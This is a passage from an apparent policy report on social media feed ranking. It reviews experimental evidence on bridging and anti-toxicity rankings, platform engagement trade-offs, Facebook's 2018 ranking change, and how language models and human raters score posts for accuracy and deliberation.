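| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five pooled | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

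The pooled fall in polarization is worth taking seriously but tiny, at less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40. That drop alone is not statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers' index is significant because it also counts how comfortable people are with having friends from each party. American polarization has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the long run, so Stray and colleagues describe the drop as reversing two and a half years of increase. This comparison conveys the size of the effect but doesn't show how long it would last if the feeds went back to normal.

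All five rankings moved polarization in the same direction. The effect was statistically significant for two of them, but the data don't show that those two work better than the rest. Diverse Approval, the ranking closest to bridging, had the smallest estimated effect. Adding penalties for hostile language to Uprank Bridging nearly tripled its estimated effect. This is consistent with what Piccardi and colleagues found when they moved hostile posts down on X, but a difference of that size could also be due to chance.

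#### Time on the platforms

Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit. These low averages count only computer use and include people who never visited a given site. Relative to them, the pooled changes were decreases of about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and an increase of about 11% on X. The separate estimate for all three sites combined is a decrease of 0.19 minutes, significant only at the 10% level.

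The pooled minutes probably reflect mainly the two Uprank rankings. They match the figures for those two rankings alone to within 0.001 of a minute, whereas a simple average of all five rankings would put the gain on X at only 0.13 minutes. The likely reason is that the statistical model compares people who enrolled on the same day and had reached the same day of treatment, and it gives most of the control group a start date in September, when the Uprank rankings began. The other three rankings began in October, so they had hardly any matching controls and can have contributed little to the pooled result.

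The rows for single rankings are therefore a better guide to how a ranking affects time spent on each platform. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking reduced polarization and raised time on X by about a sixth, but it reduced time on Facebook and Reddit. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by about a sixth and had no clear effect on the other sites. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking isn't always the best one even for its own business. That seems right for X, although all three feeds changed at once, so some people may have spent time on X that they would otherwise have spent on Facebook.

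#### A slightly worse experience

Users reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively, or seen something they considered bad for the world. This decline would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing the experiment's ten main outcomes, but the fall in polarization would not.

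Most of the decline came from "Add News" and "Challenging Stereotypes", which put posts from accounts people didn't follow into their feeds. News can be depressing, and people may dislike reading posts that contradict them. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" added no posts and had no significant effect on experience.

Northwestern University (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Democrats and Republicans on Bluesky, where researchers can build a whole feed themselves. It compared an engagement feed, a chronological feed and one that reduced the influence of the most extreme users. People had a positive experience with the chronological and reduced-influence feeds and saw less contentious content. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that the reduced-influence feed showed fewer toxic, moralizing and political posts than the engagement feed, although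 the researchers had not designed it to avoid any topic or tone. With a rule like this, a regulator would not have to define a hostile post, but someone would still have to decide which users count as extreme.

#### What did not change, and who took part

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not change participants' support for partisan violence, so it offers no direct evidence that changing ranking can prevent political violence. It also did not change their beliefs about the other side's support for violence, their willingness to see things from the other side's point of view, their well-being or their knowledge of the news. Trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

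The volunteers did at least 30% of their social media browsing in Chrome on a computer, and about 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The extension couldn't change feeds on their phones, so someone who did half their scrolling on a phone got only half the treatment. Changing feeds on every device may therefore have an effect larger than 1.5 degrees.

Many participants also dropped out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week, and 3,739 of those answered the final survey in January. People left at similar rates in every group, so dropout probably didn't cause the difference between treated and control users. But people who stayed for months may respond to a feed differently from those who removed the extension on the first day.

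It is also unclear how much the result depends on X. Among participants who hadn't used X before the treatment, polarization fell by an estimated 0.015 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero in a group of that size. When the researchers excluded only people who spent more than five minutes a week on X, the estimate stayed at 0.027.

Pooling the five rankings gave the experiment enough people to detect a small effect, but a platform can't adopt the average of five rankings. If a legislature had to choose one from the table, only two had significant effects on polarization, and one of those made people's experience worse.

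### Why switching an algorithm off may do nothing

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the null result that Guess and colleagues got from chronological feeds. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier's team paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. They assigned each person's feed at random, so some people kept the one they had been using and others had to switch. This produced two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

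Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed changed people's opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

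The difference may come from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organizations. People new to the algorithm began following more conservative activists. If they had then gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left it. Someone who has used the algorithm for years already follows such accounts, and still follows them after switching it off.

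Another possible explanation is that people who choose the chronological feed react differently to new material. Users had to select that feed themselves, and only 24% of participants had been using it. The results held when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded traits, but they could not adjust for traits that nobody recorded.

If the first explanation is right, a law that only requires an alternative feed may do little to change the opinions of a user who turns off profiling after ten years on a platform, since that user is like the people whose opinions didn't move. The same law could have more effect on someone who had just joined. The results also complicate the worry about states choosing what feeds favour, since X's ranking was already shifting users' political opinions without any state involvement.

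### Feeds and accurate beliefs

None of these feeds ranked posts by whether they were true. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024) came closer to testing the accuracy aim, using a simulated feed. The study asked three questions about the near future, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record, and three about matters of opinion, such as whether religion has been good for humanity. A group of 497 Americans voted on 12 short arguments about each question. Another 995 then gave their own view on a scale from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments, and gave their view again.

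The initial group's votes determined which arguments later readers saw. This is collaborative filtering, which uses some people's reactions to select items for others. One feed showed the arguments with the most votes of any kind. A personalized engagement feed showed liberals and conservatives the arguments their own side had upvoted, much as platforms do. A bridging feed showed the arguments whose upvotes were most evenly split between the two sides. An "intelligence-based" feed, meant to show people inconvenient facts, picked arguments that the other side liked and the reader's own side tended to pass over. A fifth feed picked arguments at random.

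Burton and colleagues repeatedly drew groups of 100 readers and checked which feed had improved the group's average forecast more. The intelligence-based feed beat the personalized engagement feed in 60% of comparisons and the random feed in 67%, but it beat the engagement feed that was the same for everyone in only 17%. On matters of opinion, the bridging feed brought people closer together than the personalized engagement feed in 65% of comparisons, but it lost to all the other feeds.

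The personalized engagement feed did worst on both accuracy and agreement, even though its readers found the arguments more insightful than readers of the other feeds did. The unpersonalized engagement feed did best on accuracy, although its readers rated its posts the least civil. If that held up on a real platform, a legislature interested in accuracy might gain more by limiting personalization than by replacing engagement as the ranking objective. But the experiment used only three forecasting questions, which is little evidence on which to base a law. Everyone with the unpersonalized feed also read the same nine arguments about those questions, so the result may be due more to those arguments than to the ranking.

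The bridging feed may also have performed poorly because its formula rewards an even split of upvotes, however few there are. An argument with 10 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from liberals and 100 from conservatives, although the second pleased far more people on both sides.

Results from real and realistic feeds give little reason to expect large gains in knowledge. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people given the Add News ranking were no better than the control group at telling real headlines from altered ones. Across all five rankings, participants who weren't Democrats did slightly worse than their counterparts in the control group. This last result may be due to chance, since it was one of many subgroup comparisons, but it is a reason not to assume that better sources produce better-informed readers.

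Moving a false post down could still help by reducing the number of people who open it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, with the same ten posts rotated through different positions. The odds that participants selected a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half than at the top, and few participants said that position had influenced them. Position made no difference to how misleading or how well made a post seemed, so a low rank doesn't warn the people who still see a false post.

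### Feedback between users

What one person clicks also affects what others see. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models this with a ranked list of news articles. Readers click an article and may then "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing. Each click adds 1 to the article's popularity, and a highlight adds a bonus.

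Suppose the bonus for each highlight is 100. Ten strongly partisan readers click article A, and three of them highlight it. A hundred moderate readers click article B, and one highlights it. A's popularity is 10 + 300 = 310, and B's is 100 + 100 = 200. A therefore ranks first with a tenth as many readers as B, and moderates who arrive later are more likely to click it because it is at the top. Without the bonus, B would lead by 100 to 10.

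The model depends on readers with extreme views highlighting more than moderates do, which earlier research has also found. Personalization strengthens the effect. When the list is fully personalized, each group's clicks affect only its own list, so readers in the centre or on the right cannot push an article down the list that left-leaning readers see. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran simulations across a wide range of settings and an experiment with hundreds of people. In both, rewarding highlights and personalizing the list made readers' choices of news more extreme and more divided. The experiment changed both features together, so only the simulations provide evidence of their separate effects. The experiment also did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

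This suggests a less ambitious rule than a bridging mandate. Regulators could require platforms such as X to reduce the extra weight they give to replies. That might weaken the loop without adding a score for post quality, although the reweighting problem would remain.

In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, described earlier, no change in ranking did much to stop users from sorting themselves by party. But Gauthier and colleagues found that ranking on the real X visibly affected whom people followed, so the simulation may understate how much a feed can change a network over time. Both studies support the sceptics on a different point: once people have built their networks, a change in ranking has to work against the accounts they already follow.

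### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement can be explained by what each change did to the posts people read. In the Meta studies, researchers changed the order of posts, or how many came from reshares or like-minded sources, regardless of the posts' tone. Hostility towards the other party stayed the same. When Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts, hostility fell slightly. X's algorithm changed the political slant of people's feeds, and their views on Trump and Ukraine shifted while their feelings about the parties did not. People seem to respond to the specific kind of content a feed shows more or less of. If so, a legislature that wants less hostility would have to target hostile posts, since removing engagement from the ranking formula may not be enough.

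The length of the experiments explains less of the difference in their results. Hostility fell no more over a few months in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge than over a week on X, and it didn't change at all among people who left X's algorithm for seven weeks. The two falls aren't strictly comparable, because the 2.1 degrees on X is a change in warmth towards the other party alone, while the 1.5 degrees in the Challenge is a change in the gap between warmth towards each party. Even so, none of these results suggests that small effects build up into large ones within half a year.

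What participants were seeing before the study matters more. Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment during an election campaign and accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. A third of what participants saw on the site was about politics or social issues, so there was a good deal of hostility to remove. Someone whose Facebook feed consists of family posts and recipes has less to gain from the same ranking. The experiment with X's two feeds also suggests that people who already use an algorithmic feed may have absorbed most of its influence before a study begins.

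### When everyone gets the new feed

Each of the experiments on live platforms changed the feeds of at most a few thousand people and left everyone else's unchanged. That design works well for measuring how a feed affects its reader, but it can't test Ovadya's main argument for a mandate, that ranking changes what people write.

Suppose a politician's posts reach a million people, ten of whom are in an experiment that ranks attacks lower. An attack loses at most ten readers, so the politician has no reason to write differently. If the whole platform adopted the ranking and attacks lost 40% of their readers, a measured post might reach more people than an attack. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, partly for this reason and partly because less hostile people also share less hostile material.

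They may be right, but some effects would work in the other direction. Writers would learn what raises the new score, and an accusation phrased as a question might score well on curiosity. Diverse Approval drew its replacement posts from a limited pool of news outlets, politicians and civic groups. If every user received posts from that pool, a small number of accounts would gain enormous audiences, and politicians would compete to be among them.

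The company would also react to a mandate. During these experiments, nobody at X or Facebook was trying to recover the engagement lost from a few thousand people. Under a mandate, the company's ordinary launch tests would lead it to adopt changes that recovered lost engagement. The experiments show how a new ranking affects readers while it stays in place. The sceptics mainly question whether it would stay in place, which no experiment on individual users can answer.

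The evidence so far favours supporters of a mandate on whether ranking matters at all, but sceptics on how much it matters. The case for just letting long-standing users turn an algorithm off looks weak. Independent re-rankers look technically feasible, since an extension re-ranked feeds on three large platforms for months without the platforms' permission. But nearly half of those who installed it removed it within a week, even though the researchers were paying them, and some were apparently confused about when they would be paid.

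Changing the feeds of whole communities could settle more of this. A platform could introduce a ranking in some countries or language groups, leave others alone for a year, and measure both what users feel and what the most widely read accounts write. Outsiders can't do this with an extension, which changes feeds one volunteer at a time. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge cost almost a million dollars to reach its few thousand participants, according to its *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*. The team's prototype for Android phones would close the largest gap in its data but would have the same limit. Only the companies can run the larger test, and a law could require them to.

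## What a different objective costs the platform

A company has reason to work around a mandate only if complying costs it money. Its incentive therefore depends largely on how much engagement, if any, it must give up for a given social benefit.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose a feed has room for two of four posts. Each post has an engagement score and a quality score, where quality could mean accuracy, civility or any other social aim. Post C scores 10 for engagement and 2 for quality, D scores 9 and 6, E scores 6 and 9, and F scores 5 and 5. The platform can build six different feeds.

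| Feed | Engagement | Quality | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | 19 | 8 | On the curve |
| C and E | 16 | 11 | On the curve |
| D and E | 15 | 15 | On the curve |
| C and F | 15 | 7 | Inside |
| D and F | 14 | 11 | Inside |
| E and F | 11 | 14 | Inside |

A feed is on the trade-off curve, which economists call a Pareto frontier, if no other feed beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. A feed of C and D is on the curve, so the platform can raise quality only by losing engagement. Switching to D and E would add 7 points of quality and lose 4 of engagement. A feed of C and F is inside the curve, because the platform could replace F with D and gain on both measures.

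A company that ranks for engagement can still end up inside the curve if it measures the wrong kind. Suppose the engagement column shows how much people use the platform over a year, but C and F draw the most clicks this week. Ranking by clicks then produces the feed with C and F, which does poorly on long-run use.

In *Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media*, Baumann, Halpern and colleagues (2024) calculated how much engagement a feed can keep when it must also be diverse, and plotted this tradeoff using Twitter data.

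Facebook tested the trade-off between reducing objectionable content and keeping users engaged in 2020, as Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) report in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*. The company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and trained a model to predict which posts they would call bad. When Facebook moved those posts down, people saw less objectionable material but opened the app less often. The team then tried a milder version that demoted more posts, each less strongly. This left more of the objectionable material in the feed, but neither visits nor time spent fell, and Facebook adopted it.

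The original feed could therefore have shown fewer bad posts without losing visits, unless the test missed a small loss. Facebook adopted only the version with no measured loss. A mandate would matter most between the two versions, where users would see fewer bad posts but the company would lose visits.

### Weeks and years

Companies care most about retention, meaning whether people keep coming back. They usually measure it by counting daily or monthly users, or visits. Cunningham writes that a company's leaders would generally give up a lot of engagement for a small increase in retention.

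A ranking change can reduce viewing time at first and increase it later. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a group that still had the old ranking. The change would have looked like a failure in a two-week launch test.

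Facebook ran something like the reverse experiment by removing many of the quality terms from some users' ranking. After a month, these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. Removing the terms that lowered the ranking of clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements had the largest effect. These two cases support the claim that companies often stop testing healthier rankings too soon. But the long-run results come from passages in books, and two cases are too few to show how often engagement recovers.

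Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait, spam and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, hate speech and partisan speech. Low-quality content gets clicks but drives users away over time, whereas sensitive content tends to keep them. A law against clickbait might therefore not reduce a platform's user numbers in the long run, while a law against hostility could reduce them for as long as it applied.

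*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The experiment used a browser extension to hide toxic posts, meaning rude, disrespectful or hostile ones, on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. The 742 participants (a count from ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025) spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements when the extension hid toxic posts. Their own posts were also less toxic. A separate survey experiment suggested that toxic posts attract people by making them curious.

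Six weeks is too short to rule out a recovery like YouTube's. Hiding a post is also a stronger step than moving it down, and Piccardi and colleagues found no clear loss of activity when they moved hostile posts down on X. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, time spent rose on X and fell on Facebook and Reddit. Users also don't always benefit from changes that hurt the company. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression.

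Part of the measured cost is business lost to rivals. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that when the extension hid toxic posts from people, they moved some of their time to platforms it didn't cover. The chronological feeds that researchers tested with Meta in 2020 cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months, and Fortune (2023) reported that the same people spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. If a rule bound every large platform at once, each company would probably lose less than these experiments suggest.

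### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

The best-documented case of a platform changing its own objective began in January 2018. Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced that the company would predict which posts people would want to discuss with friends and rank those posts higher (Mosseri 2018, *Bringing People Closer Together*). Users would see more posts from friends and family and fewer videos and articles from publishers. Zuckerberg said the aim was to improve users' well-being and strengthen their relationships, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

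Falling engagement also motivated the company. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) cites internal documents showing that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

Facebook measured success with points. A like earned 1 point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, earned 5, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30. Four long comments from people insulting one another were therefore worth as much as 120 likes. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, staff had little more than a month to set these values. They surveyed tens of thousands of users and studied the company's data, but also relied on trial and error and their own judgement. Facebook said it had tested several versions before launch.

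The change did much of what the business needed. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments declined more slowly, and tests in August 2018 showed mostly favourable effects on Facebook's number of daily users. A company will evidently give up viewing time if it expects to keep more users.

The benefits to users are harder to find. People found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but that summer many told Facebook their feeds had got worse. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months.

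Some publishers and politicians changed what they wrote. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that a post about things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them arguments about race, while posts about animals and self-care did poorly. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

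Experiments on a few thousand readers cannot detect this response by writers. The evidence for it is weaker than an experiment, since BuzzFeed had lost traffic and politicians may prefer to blame a feed for their own attacks. Facebook's spokesman also pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. But several parties in different countries described the same incentive, which supports Ovadya's premise that a ranking influences what people post.

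#### What Facebook reversed

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term that favoured posts likely to collect comments and shares as people passed them along. In early tests, weakening the term for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Staff then proposed extending it to other topics. According to an internal memo obtained by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the extension if it materially reduced "meaningful social interactions", a measure Facebook had introduced in the name of well-being.

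In 2021 Facebook went further on politics and stopped ranking political posts higher when it expected people to comment on or share them. A broader demotion of sensitive posts after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol hurt traditional publishers and users' satisfaction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite 'high and inefficient' costs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation.

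Another reversal seems not to have reduced user activity. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction from five times that of a like to zero. Nieman Lab, relaying a Washington Post report, says that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before. A company can therefore miss an improvement for years even when it wouldn't reduce activity, as Facebook did despite employees' warnings about the weight.

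According to the same documents, Facebook sometimes halved the score of a post that its systems judged harmful. A few posts had scores as high as a billion, so half was still enough to keep them at the top. A law that required platforms to halve the scores of false posts could fail to demote the ones with the largest audiences.

### Asking users what they want

YouTube ranks videos partly by survey answers. It asks some viewers what they thought of a video and predicts how everyone else would have answered. People rarely choose anything below 4 on an ordinary five-point scale, so one YouTube survey offered mostly favourable answers, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

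Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already ranked with surveys of this kind, although the Knight-Georgetown Institute found their use "far from pervasive" across the industry. The models that predict survey answers are crude. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. Several companies said at the workshop that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

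Meta has since published results for Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. When its earlier rules identified a video as matching a user's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for a model trained on survey answers. In tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved by an amount Meta did not give. So Reels, too, had room to improve satisfaction without losing engagement. But matching people's interests better doesn't necessarily make a feed more accurate or less hostile, and the gain for society was much smaller, with violations of Meta's content rules falling by 0.34%.

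#### Stated preferences and politics

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and colleagues tested how Twitter's algorithm affects the political content people see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets.

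| Measure | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm selected overall, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm increased time on the site, so people were spending more time with a feed whose political tweets they valued less.

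The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and readers felt no warmer towards their opponents. A law that made platforms follow stated preferences could therefore produce a feed that is more pleasant but shows people less disagreement.

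Milli and colleagues avoided this with a small change to how the third feed handled ties. Many tweets had the same rating, and the feed had chosen between them at random. When the researchers put the less hostile tweet first instead, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The feed's stated value to users stayed the same, because they had rated the tied tweets equally. But each person's feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and nobody scrolled through the new versions, so the study can't show whether people would have used Twitter less.

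X's heavy weight on replies may partly explain why its algorithm favours posts that go against users' values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the values that 715 American users held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to share their values (an average correlation of 0.30), but the posts that X's algorithm favoured from those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). People mostly liked and reposted what they agreed with. Their replies matched their values much less, and Democrats' replies went slightly against theirs. Epstein and colleagues suspect that users argue with posts they object to and that X then shows them more of those posts. But they recorded likes, reposts and replies from only 149 people and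 have not tested the explanation experimentally.

### Costs that only companies can see

Outsiders have measured time spent, activity and the number of advertisements people see, over periods from ten days to several months. They cannot easily measure the platform's income, because a browser extension can count advertisements but not record what each one earned, and advertisers might pay more to appear beside calmer posts. They also cannot measure retention over several years, because volunteers uninstall extensions and companies rarely publish their long experiments.

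Changing the objective can also cause political problems for a platform. Roose and colleagues describe how Facebook gave more weight to its scores for the quality of news publishers after the 2020 US election, which made mainstream outlets more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but executives said it had always been temporary. People inside the company also said that policy executives had blocked or limited other measures because they would mainly affect right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of that work, denied that political concerns had stopped them. If fear of a political backlash does influence decisions, a legal duty could make change easier, since the company could tell angry politicians that it had no choice.

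Even the companies only partly know how the weights in their ranking formulas affect retention. A large platform's formula often has hundreds of terms and adjustments, and finding the weights that maximize retention would take many large, long experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies can try only a small share of the possible combinations. Companies that warn that a mandate would ruin their business and legislators who promise that it would cost nothing may therefore both be guessing.

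The evidence favours supporters of a mandate where the target is clickbait or a badly chosen weight, such as the one on angry reactions. Companies also have the most reason to make these changes themselves, so a law would mainly speed them up. The sceptics have the better case on hostile and partisan content, because the measured losses are larger and a company would keep trying to recover them. To find out how large the losses are, a platform could give several groups of users different weights for the same social aim for at least a year, and publish the effects on retention, advertising income and what people see. Cooper and Chapman note that product teams already run thousands of experiments a year. A regulator would mostly need the power to choose some of the weights and see the results.

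## Turning accuracy and deliberation into a score

Choosing a weight achieves little if the score it multiplies measures the wrong thing. A platform can count clicks, but it can't directly measure truth or good argument. Someone has to decide what counts as accurate or deliberative, and a program has to apply that decision to millions of posts a day.

### Scores for accuracy

The easiest way to score a post for accuracy is to score its source. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, judges them on nine published criteria, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Drops NewsGuard Probe After Yearlong Dispute* (2026). Suppose a platform turns an outlet's rating into a score of 0.9. Every article from that outlet gets 0.9, whether it is a correct football result or an inaccurate report about a vaccine, and an eyewitness who posts independently gets no score. Stray and colleagues accepted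 this coarseness in their Add News ranking, for which they chose outlets that both NewsGuard and another rating company, Ad Fontes, listed as highly reliable.

A platform can use fact-checks to score claims instead of outlets. It might count "false" as 0 and "true" as 1, and copy the number to other posts making the same claim. This is more precise, but most posts never get a score, and a false claim can spread for hours before anyone checks it. A platform can also ask ordinary users. If five people rate the accuracy of a headline at 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, its score is the average, 0.4. Averaging cancels out individual quirks but not a mistake that most raters share. X tries to avoid that problem in Community Notes by requiring agreement between people who usually disagree.

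Language models could extend source ratings to outlets that no expert has reviewed. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) gave three models the homepages of 2,302 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, and GPT-4o mini marked 33% of those as unreliable. All three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with centrist or left-leaning ones.

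Such errors do more damage on a platform where most outlets are reliable. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outlets are unreliable. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 33% of the rest would flag 45 unreliable outlets and about 314 reliable ones. Demoting every flagged outlet would mostly penalize reliable outlets, and disproportionately those on the right.

Those three models are old by now, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes, but one problem could persist. In their explanations, the models associated reliability with a neutral tone and local news, and unreliability with sensationalism. A publisher of false stories can easily adopt a calm tone. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites a broader test by Yang and Menczer, which included satirical and non-English outlets. ChatGPT's ratings correlated with those of human experts at only 0.54.

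Expert ratings can become a political target. In February 2026 NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, over an order that barred a newly merged advertising company from relying on NewsGuard's ratings because they reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" (NewsGuard, 2026). In April the FTC dropped a related investigation of NewsGuard after three large advertising agencies agreed not to collude in using such ratings to decide where to buy ads (The Washington Times, 2026). An appeals court has since questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the company suffered, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. A ranking rule that depended on one company's list could lose its accuracy score if a later government turned against that company.

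### Scores for deliberation

To score deliberation, researchers break it down into traits that a reader can recognize in a text. For *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues worked with Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online abuse, to label 11,973 comments from news sites. A comment shows reasoning if it makes specific or well-reasoned points without disrespect, compassion if it expresses concern or support for other people's feelings, and moral outrage if it directs anger or disgust at people who violate ethical standards. One of their examples of moral outrage is "Plagiarism sickens me because its motive is vanity." This comment gives a reason and attacks no political group, but a feed that penalized moral outrage would still rank it lower.

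People often disagree about these traits. Researchers measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In earlier data, crowd workers who labelled comments on their own reached 0.19 to 0.31, depending on the trait. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues hired a small group of raters who trained together and discussed hard cases every week. This group reached 0.44 to 0.63. Higher agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, because people who discuss their ratings can converge on a shared mistake. None of the raters in the group placed themselves in the political centre or to the right of it, and one found it hard to stay unbiased about far-right politics.

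A program trained on such labels, called a classifier, gives each new post a number for each trait. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" ranking averaged the numbers for the positive traits, then subtracted half the average for each of two groups of negative traits. A post that averaged 0.6 on the positive traits and 0.4 and 0.2 on the two negative groups would score 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. Stray and colleagues dropped several classifiers that didn't work. One for "nuance" mostly measured comment length, so anyone could have raised their score by writing more. Those for profanity and flirtation flagged too many constructive comments.

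#### Prompting a model with a social-science scale

A language model can score posts from written instructions, without special training. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) started from eight anti-democratic attitudes that political scientists measure in surveys. Piccardi and colleagues later took the same approach on X. Jia's team rated each post from 1 to 3 on how much it would promote each attitude in its readers, then added up the ratings for a total between 8 and 24, with higher totals meaning more harmful posts. Two of the researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand. They then used 205 of the posts to refine instructions for GPT-4 and the other 200 to test it.

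The invented post "Those crooked Republicans have destroyed this country forever" gets a 3 on both hostility to the other party and opposition to bipartisanship, because it contains both name-calling and exaggeration. It gets a 2 on both support for partisan violence and support for undemocratic practices, although it supports neither, because insults or exaggeration are enough for a 2. Its total on these four scales is 10 out of 12. A post reporting that the two parties had agreed on a road-repair bill would score 4, the minimum.

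A calmer post might read, "Our party should close polling stations in areas that vote for the other side." The instructions list this practice as undemocratic. But a rating of 3 also requires name-calling and exaggeration, a 2 is for posts that don't support undemocratic practices, and a 1 is for posts with none of these features. The post fits none of these ratings, so the instructions don't determine which one GPT-4 should give.

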